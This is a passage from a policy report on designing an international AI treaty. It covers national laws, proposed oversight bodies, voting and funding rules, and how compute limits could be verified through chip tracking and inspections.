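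The government's next actions looked less voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. The Brennan Center (2026) described a ban on foreigners using the new Fable model, but in effect the whole public lost access. The models became available again on 1 July. Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it waited for approval before a general release.

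The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps together amount to licensing. The think tank opposes much of the administration's policy, but accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Its description is persuasive, because a company that has just seen a rival lose its best products is unlikely to treat the next request as optional. But a practice that depends on pressure is weaker than a licence. A developer could challenge it in court, and export law may be a poor basis for it. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog notes that in May 2025 the administration itself rescinded the rule that would have put model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on the control list.

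The finished framework is also secret. Conner (2026), who also wrote the think tank's analysis, asked in an October article for Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions*, which models the framework covers, who has seen it and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question is important for a treaty because American developers could hardly take part in joint testing if their own government forbade such sharing.

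By the end of 2026, the United States had something close to pre-release testing above a capability threshold. Supporters of a treaty can take this as evidence that even a government opposed to licensing will intervene when a model seems dangerous enough. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* adds that the benchmark could support a mandatory system later. But other parties to a treaty could not rely on a duty that a president can drop without a vote, or compare their tests with a classified one.

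California's frontier AI law, SB 53, places its main duties on developers that have annual revenues above $500 million and train models using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. They must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The framework must explain how the developer assesses catastrophic risks, but the developer chooses which tests to run and which results would stop a release.

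California cannot join a treaty, because the Constitution reserves that power to the federal government. The federal government could cite California's SB 53 as partly meeting a treaty obligation, but it would then depend on a law that the state legislature can repeal. Congress could instead pass a national statute. A 1920 Supreme Court ruling on migratory birds allows it to implement a valid treaty even on subjects the Constitution would otherwise leave to the states.

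### China

China's constitution gives the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature's permanent body, the power to ratify treaties and important agreements. Under a 1990 law on treaty procedure, these include any treaty whose provisions differ from Chinese statutes. The State Council, the central government, can approve many others.

China's constitution does not state what rank a treaty has in domestic law. Some statutes, such as the Civil Procedure Law, give priority to treaties on the same subject. The 2023 Foreign Relations Law requires the country to perform its treaties in good faith and to take "appropriate measures" to apply them, but also says that applying them must not harm sovereignty, security or the public interest. An AI treaty would therefore probably take effect through new statutes or regulations, and the government would have a legal basis for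 reading its duties narrowly.

China could build on its 2023 measures on generative AI, which require a security assessment before a company offers the public a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise society. Because the requirement depends on the service's audience and influence, the measures would not cover a company that trained a model skilled at cyberattacks and kept it for its own staff. To implement a duty to test dangerous models, China would need to also require assessments based on a model's capabilities.

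### What twenty jurisdictions have put into law

Most countries have no frontier developer, and for them the practical question is how much of their existing law a treaty could use. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, from August 2026, examines the EU and nineteen others: the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Switzerland in Europe; Canada, Brazil, Peru and Chile in the Americas; South Africa, Kenya and Nigeria in Africa; Israel and the United Arab Emirates in the Middle East; and Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, India and Australia in the Asia-Pacific.

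Five researchers searched official texts published up to 30 July 2026. They included a document if it defined general-purpose AI or a recognised type of it, such as generative AI, or if it had provisions aimed at the special risks of such models. They then looked for provisions in four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating and verifying models, prohibiting and detecting dangerous conduct, and reporting serious incidents. They generally counted each section of a document as one provision.

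The researchers recorded each provision's legal force, who had to act, and whether it concerned a model or a system built on one. If a complete search of an area found nothing, they recorded a confirmed absence. They found 382 provisions in 101 documents and recorded 205 confirmed absences. Outside experts checked the results for each country.

| Finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Provisions in binding law | 85 of 382 (22%) |
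| Binding provisions held by the EU and Brazil together | 44 of 85 |
| Jurisdictions with no binding provision of their own | 10 of 20 |
| Binding documents that define general-purpose AI or a type of it | 5 of 20 |
| Evaluation provisions in binding law | 6 of 136 |
| Evaluation provisions that allow or require self-assessment | 90 of 136 |
| Prohibitions on uses, compared with capabilities | 90 to 24 |
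| Prohibitions that name no way of detecting a breach | 56% of 127 |

Prohibitions on uses are nearly four times as common as prohibitions on capabilities, mainly because countries can extend laws they already have. A state that punishes fraud or abusive images can add the AI version to an existing statute, with police and courts ready to enforce it. Few countries have an older law about what a computer program can do. None of the 127 prohibitions sets a capability level at which it takes effect.

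The abstract states that no jurisdiction outside the EU places a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models, but the body of the paper twice attributes such a duty to South Korea, under Article 30 of its AI Framework Act. Article 30 tells companies that supply "high-impact" AI, a category based mostly on use, to endeavour to obtain certification beforehand. The inconsistency is probably about whether an obligation to try counts as a binding duty. A separate article requires companies with very large models to assess and reduce their risks. The safest conclusion is that only the EU clearly orders developers to test a model because of its capability.

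A new treaty on uses could therefore rely on existing statutes and regulators in many of these countries, while a treaty on capabilities would usually need new legislation. This is less of an obstacle in countries without a frontier developer, because the legislation would cover few companies there. Those countries could still require proof of testing before a foreign model enters their market.

The study cannot show what happens in practice, because its researchers read rules, not company records. A rule's legal status can be a poor guide to how companies treat it. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", and a bank in the United Arab Emirates that ignores its central bank's guidance risks losing its licence. The 22% figure may therefore understate the pressure on companies, or overstate it if the binding rules are not enforced, which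 nobody checked.

The researchers chose the jurisdictions partly for regional spread and for the languages they could read, so the percentages do not represent the whole world. They left out the United States, China, and all rules on defence and national security. They based their categories partly on EU law, which makes the EU's rules look more complete than a neutral scheme might. An AI model helped extract or translate about four fifths of the records, but a researcher checked each one against the original text.

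*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a second survey, found a similar gap by another method. Its Chinese and international contributors, led by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, rated how well 24 countries had prepared for frontier risks. Most countries' institutions were stronger than their arrangements for technical evaluation, verification and compliance. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

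### One duty in two legal systems

A treaty might require each party to ensure that developers test every model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP for dangerous capabilities before release. The EU and South Korea have laws that come close to this requirement, and the table shows how much of it those laws would meet without amendment.

| Part of the duty | EU | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of joining the treaty | Binds the EU and its member states | The treaty has the same rank as a statute |
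| Models covered | Above 10²⁵ FLOP, unless the developer rebuts the presumption | Above 10²⁶ FLOP, and only if two further conditions hold |
| What the developer must do | Evaluate the model, including adversarial testing | Identify, assess and reduce risks |
| Source of detailed methods | A voluntary code of practice | Ministry notices |
| Outside tester required | No | No |

Adversarial testing means deliberately trying to make a model do something dangerous. South Korea's two other conditions concern whether the model is state of the art and how severe its effects could be.

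The treaty's requirements could change as soon as countries turn them into national law. A Korean court could in principle apply the treaty as law, but the words "each party shall ensure" place the duty on the state, so the government would still have to make developers comply. Translators might also replace "test" with a word closer to "assess", which could let a developer judge a model's skill at cyberattacks by reading about similar models instead of running the model itself.

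The duty could also become narrower if national law uses a different trigger from the treaty's. The model in the earlier example took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which is above the treaty's threshold. The EU would presume that it poses systemic risk, but its developer could avoid the duty by persuading the Commission otherwise. In South Korea, the model would fall outside the national rule. The Korean government could correct this quite quickly, since the compute threshold and the other conditions are set by decree. The EU would have to amend the AI Act to remove the developer's right to rebut the presumption.

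The reverse is true of the required action. EU law already makes evaluation mandatory, but South Korea's legislature would probably have to amend its act to make testing part of risk assessment. Until then, a Korean developer could write a thorough report on fairness and public health without testing whether the model can break into a practice network.

Both governments would also have to decide what counts as releasing a model. If release means the first sale to a customer, the developer can use an untested model internally for months. Both laws also exempt defence and national security, so a model built only for an army could escape testing even if the treaty had no such exemption.

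Neither law requires an outside tester, so each developer could choose its own tools, number of attempts and judges, leading to the uneven results described in the section on capability. Drafters could prevent much of this by defining "test" and "release" in an annex, listing the permitted exceptions, and setting a minimum number of attempts for each dangerous ability. Negotiations would then take longer, because each definition would force some governments to change a law they had recently passed.

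## Which body sets the standards and who controls it

If a treaty leaves terms such as "test" and "release" to an annex, some body has to write the annex and keep it up to date. Somebody also has to find out how dangerous models are, decide who complies and respond when something goes wrong. States could give all this work to one organisation or divide it among several. It consists of five main functions:

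- Scientific assessment: estimating, for example, how much a model helps someone attack a hospital's network.
- Standard-setting: deciding how much help is too much and what a developer must then do.
- Certification: finding formally that a state or a company meets the standard.
- Inspection: gathering the evidence for that finding.
- Crisis coordination: warning other countries while a model is breaking into hospitals, for example, and agreeing on a response.

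### Functions that conflict

Scientists who also set the rules may soften their findings if they know a certain number will trigger expensive duties. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, the food standards body behind the sardine dispute in the previous section, separates the two jobs: independent experts estimate how much of an additive people can safely eat, and governments then set the limits. The United Nations has made a similar division for AI, though neither of the two bodies involved can adopt binding standards. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel to assess evidence and a separate Global Dialogue on AI Governance to build agreement among countries.

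One body cannot easily coordinate crisis responses and inspect developers. A developer that discovers its model attacking a hospital should warn others within hours, but it may call its lawyers first if the body that receives the warning can also punish it. For this reason, American pilots report near misses to the space agency NASA rather than to the aviation regulator, which can suspend their licences.

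A body that both writes a test and certifies those who pass it has a reason to keep quiet about flaws in the test, because admitting one casts doubt on every certificate it has issued. Promoting a technology can also conflict with keeping it safe. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, after critics complained that it was too close to the industry.

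Five separate organisations, however, would compete for the same few hundred specialist testers, and an inspector's discovery might take months to reach the people who write the tests. With so few experts, separate departments within one organisation may be more realistic, provided the scientists can publish without the approval of those who set the standards.

### Certifying states instead of companies

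*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify states, not companies or AI projects. States would agree on minimum standards for regulating civilian AI, and the IAIO would check whether each state's regulatory system met them. National regulators would still deal with developers.

Members would enforce certification through two kinds of trade restriction. They would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified state, and they could refuse to export inputs such as specialised chips to that state. The IAIO could eventually make imposing these restrictions a condition of certification. Normally, states have to coordinate to punish a rule-breaker, and each is tempted to leave it to the others. Under this condition, a member that kept trading with the rule-breaker would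 risk losing its own certificate, so states would have to coordinate to avoid enforcing the rules. This assumes that the restrictions would hurt the uncertified state and that trade law allows them.

In the triage example, the software firm's country and the hospital's country would both check whether the developer's country had a certificate. Without one, the hospital could not import the tool, even if it ranked patients well.

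Trager and colleagues borrow from three existing organisations. In aviation, ICAO audits how well each state oversees its airlines but cannot stop an airline from flying, and its members impose the consequences. When the US aviation authority finds that a foreign regulator falls short of ICAO standards, that country's airlines cannot add flights to American cities. This restriction applied to Mexico's airlines from May 2021 to September 2023.

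In shipping, the country where a ship is registered certifies it under IMO rules, and inspectors in foreign ports can detain it if it does not comply. Inspectors also apply the main safety rules to ships from non-member countries, so an owner gains little by registering in one of those countries.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering, has no treaty. Its members agree on recommendations, assess how well countries apply them, and publish lists of countries with serious weaknesses. Banks then treat business with those countries as riskier. Pakistan passed a series of new laws while it was on the "grey list" from 2018 to 2022.

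These organisations show that certifying states can work when countries already agree on what competent regulation looks like. Trager and colleagues set the same condition for AI, saying their system would apply once states agreed enough on minimum standards. States do not currently agree on how to test a model for dangerous abilities, so an auditor would have little to judge a national regulator against.

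### Graded certificates

The IAIO would focus on frontier models, which Trager and colleagues define as general models capable enough to endanger public safety. They say the approach could extend to other AI, but it would exclude systems that states build for their armed forces or intelligence services.

The IAIO could issue separate certificates for frontier models and medical AI, because a single certificate would be a poor way to apply graded standards. A country might regulate medical AI very well but not know how to test a frontier model. If it failed a single assessment covering both, hospitals abroad would lose good triage tools because of an unrelated weakness. Under separate certificates, the developer's country would need one for frontier models, which would show that its regulator can order tests and stop a release. The software firm's country would need one for medical AI. A country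 that only used imported tools might need neither, although its hospitals would still have to follow its own patient safety law.

Separate certificates would also reduce the cost for poorer countries. Trager and colleagues suggest that the IAIO could monitor companies for states that lack the staff to do it. A country with one small AI firm could then join without building a regulator for it.

Certifying states rather than companies also saves work if there are thousands of companies to check, but there are few frontier developers. Belfield, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects frontier governance to concern the five to ten largest developers. Assessing ten companies directly would take an international body less work than assessing the regulators of a hundred states. The better argument for certifying states is that governments with frontier developers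 will not give foreign staff access to their companies' secrets.

However, a national regulator may protect its own country's companies. The US aviation authority was among the most respected in the world when it approved the Boeing 737 MAX, after leaving much of the safety work to Boeing's employees. Two crashes then killed 346 people. Certifying the authority as competent would not have revealed the fault in the aircraft. In the same way, the IAIO could certify a national regulator and still miss that regulator's mistake about a particular AI model. The IAIO would therefore need some way to re-examine a sample of the regulator's decisions.

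### An atomic energy agency for AI

The usual alternative is an organisation modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA has its own treaty, employs its own inspectors and can report breaches to the UN Security Council. It also grades its checks by quantity. For example, it treats 8 kg of plutonium as an amount that might be enough for a bomb, and tries to detect the loss of that much before it could be made into one.

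An agency of this kind would differ from the IAIO mainly in sending its own staff to companies or data centres. Trager and colleagues prefer national regulators because they can respond quickly to a breach and their involvement lowers the risk that secrets will spread. An agency's staff would be less likely than national regulators to favour the home country's developer, so the choice depends on whether states fear espionage or favouritism more.

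Belfield combines an agency with three other institutions, starting with national law. A developer would notify its government before training a model above a compute threshold, which would start at 10²⁶ FLOP and rise over time. Later, the developer might need approval to train the model, based on a safety case for the run, and approval to release it, based on independent tests.

An International AI Agency would harmonise these laws and monitor compliance. It would grow out of cooperation between national AI safety institutes, starting with joint evaluations and ending with trial inspections of data centres. It would also promote research and share the benefits of AI, much as the IAEA both promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks for weapons. Sharing the benefits would give countries without a frontier developer something in return for joining, but the agency might hesitate to declare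 a model unsafe if it had promised to share it.

A Secure Chips Agreement would allow only states with certified national rules to import the most advanced chips. Belfield notes that many steps in making these chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each item of export-controlled nuclear equipment has six to 59 manufacturers. This concentration makes access to chips a strong incentive to adopt certified rules, and it gives the few governments that control those companies more influence than any voting rule is likely to give them.

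The last institution is a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models together. It would start with a pilot project, gradually absorb other projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries. Belfield argues that this would be safer and more legitimate than leaving frontier training to technology companies or rival national projects. China would probably disagree, because the country leading the project would also have the most influence over who could buy chips. In July 2025, China proposed its own institution, a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai.

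All four institutions deal with capability, and none would set rules for medical or other uses. Belfield accepts that the case for them would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly, because developers would then need less compute. Algorithms are improving quickly, so the agency would need some way to cover models that fall outside the chip agreement.

### Canada's Technology Stability Board

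Canada's proposal draws on financial regulation. In June 2026, after US export controls had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Prime Minister Mark Carney compared dependence on a few powerful models to the links between banks during the 2008 financial crisis, according to The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*. In September, he said a global "technology stability" body resembling the Financial Stability Board would make sense. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, then raised the idea with G7 and G20 governments and said the body would evaluate models before release, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026).

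The G20 created the Financial Stability Board in 2009. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, who agree on recommendations by consensus. Its charter creates no legal obligations, which is one reason governments could set it up within months. Members follow its recommendations mainly because other members review their compliance and investors notice if they fall short.

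National supervisors examine banks, and the Financial Stability Board does not examine individual banks before they offer a new product. A similar board for AI that evaluated models before release would need laboratories, staff with security clearance and access to unreleased models, none of which the Financial Stability Board has needed. It could perhaps coordinate tests by national institutes and compare their results. But if it had no legal powers, a developer could refuse to take part unless the developer's own government insisted.

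The proposal was still at an early stage at the end of 2026. Carney and President Xi Jinping agreed to strengthen cooperation when they met on 17 November, according to a Canadian account that named no mechanism or timetable (EconoTimes, *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks*, 2026). On 3 December, Solomon said that something had to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026).

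Membership will affect what the board can do. The G7, a group of wealthy democracies that doesn't include China, could agree more easily but would leave out many of the leading developers. The G20 includes both China and the United States. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, wants the United Kingdom to use its G20 presidency to seek global safeguards against loss of control, and thinks this needs the support of both countries. Getting that support will be difficult. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reports that Canada and 19 other countries called for stronger oversight of AI at the UN in September, while the United States was rejecting any push to regulate it.

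| Body | Legal basis | Members | Main powers | Capability and use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Organization | Agreement among states, with force from their trade laws | Open to all, but may start small | Sets minimum standards and certifies states | Frontier models first; could extend to uses |
| Belfield's national rules | National law | States with frontier developers | Approve training and release | Compute threshold, then capability tests |
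| Belfield's International AI Agency | Grows out of cooperation between safety institutes | Allies first | Monitors national rules and shares benefits | Capability only |
| Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement | Agreement built on export controls | States that export or import advanced chips | Denies chips to uncertified states | Compute only |
| Belfield's partnership | Agreement between governments and companies | The United States and allies | Trains frontier models | Frontier models only |
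| Technology Stability Board | Not settled | Under discussion in the G7 and G20 | Evaluates models before release | Tests of models; no rules by use proposed |

### Counting votes

If the body that sets standards gave each state one vote, countries that only use AI could easily outvote those with frontier developers. Requiring a majority in each group, known as a double majority, would prevent this. The Montreal Protocol has a similar rule for adopting adjustments, which protects both developing countries and the others.

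Suppose an AI organisation has 100 members, ten of which have frontier developers, and everybody votes.

| Proposal | Yes votes from 10 frontier states | Yes votes from 90 other states | One state, one vote | Majority in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the compute threshold | 3 | 80 | Passes, 83 to 17 | Fails |
| Raise the compute threshold | 9 | 30 | Fails, 39 to 61 | Fails |
| Fix the number of attempts in cyberattack tests | 6 | 50 | Passes, 56 to 44 | Passes |

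Any proposal that passes under a double majority would also pass under one state, one vote, because more than half of each group is always more than half of the total. A double majority only makes change harder, so whatever rule the treaty starts with tends to stay in place. Blocking a proposal takes 50 states under one state, one vote, but under a double majority it takes five of the ten frontier states or 45 of the other 90.

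If the United States and China were the only members of the frontier group, a majority would require both, so each would have a veto. A broader definition of the group, such as the twelve-month distance from the frontier that Brundage and colleagues use, might bring in several more countries and end the individual vetoes. The two leading countries would therefore probably argue for a narrow definition, and drafters should settle the definition before the voting rule.

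Drafters could also reverse the default, so that a threshold proposed by experts takes effect unless a majority of each group votes against it. In the first example, seven frontier states and ten others opposed a lower threshold. Under this rule it would still take effect, because most of the other group supported it. This would keep the standard up to date, but frontier states could no longer block a threshold on their own and might refuse to join.

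The voting rule could vary with the kind of standard. One state, one vote is reasonable for medical standards, because all states have patients and much the same interest in how well a triage tool ranks them. A limit on frontier training constrains a few countries whose cooperation the treaty needs, and they may cooperate only if decisions require a double majority.

Countries that lose a vote on a standard may not follow it. In 2012 the members of Codex voted 69 to 67 to set limits on how much ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs leaner, can remain in meat. China and the EU, which had opposed the standard, kept their bans on the drug. A body whose standards are voluntary gains little by narrowly outvoting its largest members. A body that can restrict trade could enforce such a result, so large countries have good reason to insist on a larger majority first.

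### Seats and expert panels

A body with more than a hundred members usually leaves most decisions to a smaller board. The IAEA's board has 35 members. In practice, the outgoing board chooses 13, mainly for their advanced nuclear technology, and the general conference elects the other 22. ICAO elects its Council in three groups: states of chief importance in air transport, states that contribute most to navigation facilities, and states chosen so that every region is represented.

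Trager and colleagues would include frontier states, non-frontier states, technical experts and civil society on the IAIO's board. They want its procedures to prevent states from using the organisation for political ends outside its mandate. It matters whether the experts and civil society groups would have votes. The ILO offers a precedent for giving votes to people outside government. Each country sends four delegates who vote separately: two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. But the ILO can identify representative unions and employers' federations, while no organisation represents everyone a frontier model might harm.

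An expert panel without a vote can still influence standards if the treaty lets it choose what to investigate. Under the EU's AI Act, a panel of independent experts can alert the European Commission to a model that may pose systemic risk, even if the model is below the compute threshold. A treaty could give its panel a similar right and require the board to reply publicly by a deadline, including when it decides not to act.

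Governments would want to know who appoints the panel and what its members earn elsewhere. If every country nominated its own experts, some would defend their government's position. If the panel excluded anyone with recent ties to a developer, it would lose many of the people who understand frontier models best. The panel could instead hear evidence from company staff but exclude them from writing its conclusions.

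### Money

A body that relies on one government for its budget risks losing that money if it makes a decision the government opposes. The United States supplied 22% of UNESCO's budget until 2011, when it stopped paying after UNESCO admitted Palestine as a member. An AI treaty could cap each country's share of the budget and build up a reserve, so that the body could still pay its testers if a large member stopped contributing.

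The IMO charges members largely by the size of their merchant fleets, so countries with large ship registries, such as Liberia and Panama, are among the biggest contributors. An equivalent AI body would charge members by frontier training compute. This seems fair, since the body's work would grow with the number and size of frontier models, but most of the money would come from one or two countries.

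States could also collect a levy from developers. If six developers each spent $5 billion a year on training, a levy of 0.3% would raise

6 × $5 billion × 0.003 = $90 million a year.

If one developer left the system, the body would lose a sixth of this income. If the treaty fixed the rate and governments collected the money, a developer would find it harder to threaten the body's budget over an unwelcome test result than if it paid the testers directly.

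### What role companies should have

Frontier companies have also made proposals. At a G7 lunch in June 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led alliance to set AI rules. Canada supported the idea, but the lunch produced no binding outcome (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). In July, Hassabis called for a US-led standards body to vet frontier models before release and slow the industry if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning their own Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

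The model for both bodies is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers and can fine or expel them. The industry funds it, but most brokers who deal with the public must join by law. A federal agency supervises it and approves most of its rules, and its board has more public members than industry ones. Without similar safeguards, the members of an AI authority might be able to write lenient tests or leave when a test became inconvenient.

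Companies can reasonably say that they know the most about frontier models and can update a test in weeks. A treaty body might therefore use test methods from a company-run authority, as medical regulators use IEC standards. That authority would be a poor choice for setting the thresholds, because developers profit directly from lenient ones and Chinese developers would have little reason to trust limits chosen by their American competitors.

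Companies can also influence standards less visibly, through staff, research funding and drafting. Two of the twelve people who wrote the IAIO proposal worked at Microsoft, which the paper discloses. This does not make the proposal wrong, and the proposal would subject Microsoft to regulation. Still, a treaty body should publish the comments it receives from companies and its reasons for changing a draft, so that outsiders can see whose wording is in the final text.

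### Countries that mainly use AI

Most of the world's hospitals, including the one in the triage example, are in countries without a frontier developer. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in November 2026 that countries exposed to AI should have a voice in decisions about it, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026). By contrast, the FATF's roughly 40 members write rules that about 200 countries and territories have agreed to follow, and countries outside the group can suffer serious economic harm when it lists them.

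A country without frontier AI developers may benefit more from information than from a vote. If a new model can break into hospital networks, the country's health ministry needs to know before attackers do, and it needs help to fix the flaws in time. A treaty could give every party a right to early warnings and to summaries of test results with the dangerous details removed. It could also let any ten parties demand a review of a particular model. Countries without frontier developers could then start a review without first persuading a frontier state, though the review might not lead to a restriction.

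Small countries could also share seats. At the International Monetary Fund, one director may represent more than 20 countries. This gives them a full-time representative whom none could easily afford alone, although the director has to cast all their votes the same way even when they disagree.

### One new body or several existing ones

Supporters of a single new body can argue that it could assess the whole of a system with several uses, such as the hospital agent in the section on use, and apply the same definitions throughout. A small country would need only one delegation, and developers could not take a proposal to whichever forum was most favourable.

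The best argument against a single body is that it would take years to create and one failure could affect everything it regulates. If its members deadlocked over frontier models, they might also hold up rules for cars and hospitals. The vehicle forum, the IMO and the ILO each adopted AI rules in 2026 because they already had members, staff and procedures. Trager and colleagues want states to agree on the structure of the IAIO within six months of a summit, which would be unusually fast for an international organisation.

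Those who prefer several bodies value their expertise. They can add that existing bodies can cooperate, as the UN's food and health agencies do in running Codex together. If one body failed, the others would suffer little harm, and the United States could stay out of a disputed forum and still work in the others.

The strongest argument against relying on existing bodies is that, even if they cooperated perfectly, none of them would test the underlying model for skill at cyberattacks. Giving that task to the IMO or the vehicle forum would make little sense. National institutes can test a model, but that doesn't give them power over a foreign developer.

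This favours a new body that only assesses frontier models, alongside the domain bodies that already regulate uses. The two would need a formal connection. A medical regulator could require a current certificate for the underlying model before approving the triage tool, and the new body could warn the regulator before withdrawing a certificate. The regulator would then decide how long hospitals could keep using the old version, since it knows best how dangerous it would be to switch the tool off overnight.

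## Checking whether states and companies comply

An AI treaty binds states, but companies do most of the work it regulates, so it needs two kinds of check. The first is whether a state has passed the required laws and applies them, and the second is whether a company or computing site did what it declared.

A company can fail to comply when its government complies, and the reverse is also possible. If the developer in the triage example hides a training run from a competent regulator, it has broken the law, but its government may have done everything the treaty requires. If the government passes a good law on testing but never hires anybody to enforce it, the government is in breach even if the developer tests every model carefully.

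The evidence also depends on the kind of standard.

| Standard | Evidence about a company or site | Evidence about a state |
|---|---|---|
| Compute limit | Records of chips, power use and training runs | Whether its list of computing sites is complete |
| Capability limit | Tests by people with access to the model | Whether its testers are competent and can stop a release |
| Rule on a use | Audits of the product, and incident reports | Whether its regulator inspects products and acts on problems |

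### Finding the chips

The proposals for compute limits in the section on capability would work only if somebody could detect a breach. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that wherever anyone has enough chips to break an agreement, those chips must be under a "control regime" that can detect and stop a violation. They divide the task into three sub-problems:

- preventing escape, so that nobody uses the chips at a monitored site for prohibited training;
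- preventing uncontrolled acquisition, so that new chips go only to monitored sites;
- detecting hidden capacity, which means finding existing chips that nobody has declared.

Of eight proposals compared in one study, seven would send inspectors to computing sites, and seven would keep a register of where chips are. Six would use satellites to search for undeclared sites. The other two, by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Aguirre, have no measures for finding hidden chips.

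Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could control the chips they know about, because they could cut the power to a monitored site as a last resort. Governments could also track new chips, since very few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all the most advanced processors, the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory. Both tasks become more expensive as the compute limit falls, but they remain possible because inspectors follow each chip individually.

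Finding undeclared sites is the first task to fail. Of an estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world, researchers could trace 15.7 million, or 78%, to the company that owns them. About 1.1 million of the rest are attributed to China. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the remaining chips, but they expect roughly a million to stay unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't show which building it is in. A search of public sources, which looked only for large sites, located 15% of the chips.

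Satellites can reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips need. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, and there are far more of them. By one estimate, the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open study, so intelligence agencies may well do better. But it also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten do not think inspectors could rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state were trying to hide it.

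How much this matters depends on the limit. At half their peak speed, 10,000 H100 chips perform about 4.9 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, which gives the following times.

| Training limit | Time for 10,000 chips to reach it |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.3 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 23 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 6.4 years |

Satellites would therefore help greatly in policing a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, because a site too small for them to find would need more than six years to exceed it. They would help little with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. The strictest proposals are the hardest to check, and the problem gets worse with time. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, a run that needs 10,000 chips today will need about 1,100 in two years.

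Koopmanschap and Barten consider only whether enforcement is technically possible, and only for specialised AI chips. They leave out commercial secrecy, national sovereignty and how the United States and China would check each other. Political obstacles may well prevent verification before technical ones do. Barnett points out that even a state that has honestly declared all its chips must convince its rivals that it has, and they will want to know what is inside its military data centres.

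### What the strictest draft asks of states

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, shows how much checking a very low limit would need. Each party would have to:

1. move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to a declared site within 120 days;
2. give an international technical body a register of these chips, and update it at least every 90 days;
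3. give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, and wait for approval;
4. accept continuous checks on what the chips are doing, through inspectors, cameras, power measurements and repeats of declared computations;
5. let the body track new chips from the factory to a declared site, and stop production wherever tracking is impossible.

A developer planning a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to report it in advance and give the body's staff supervised access to all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and they could not take any data away. If the body could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

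Officials could check compliance with the draft's restrictions on AI research by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff.

The triage tool would probably survive. People could go on using existing models, and adapting one to a medical task takes little compute. If the software firm trained the 400-billion-parameter model once on three million notes of 500 tokens each, it would use

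6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10⁹) = 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP,

which is below the level at which monitoring starts. The body could also make exceptions for medical technology. But the model's developer could not train a larger general-purpose successor.

Many of the methods have precedents. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras at nuclear facilities, and the US nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant. AI inspectors, however, would read the training code of a rival country's most valuable companies. The draft would allow less physical access to sensitive sites such as military data centres, although Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other parties might find this unfair.

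In a challenge inspection, inspectors visit a site because one party suspects that another has failed to declare it or is violating the treaty there. Under the draft, an Executive Council would have to approve these inspections. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, and it would need consensus for any proactive decision. If that rule covered inspections, either country could block a visit to its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote against it within 12 hours, though no state has ever requested one.

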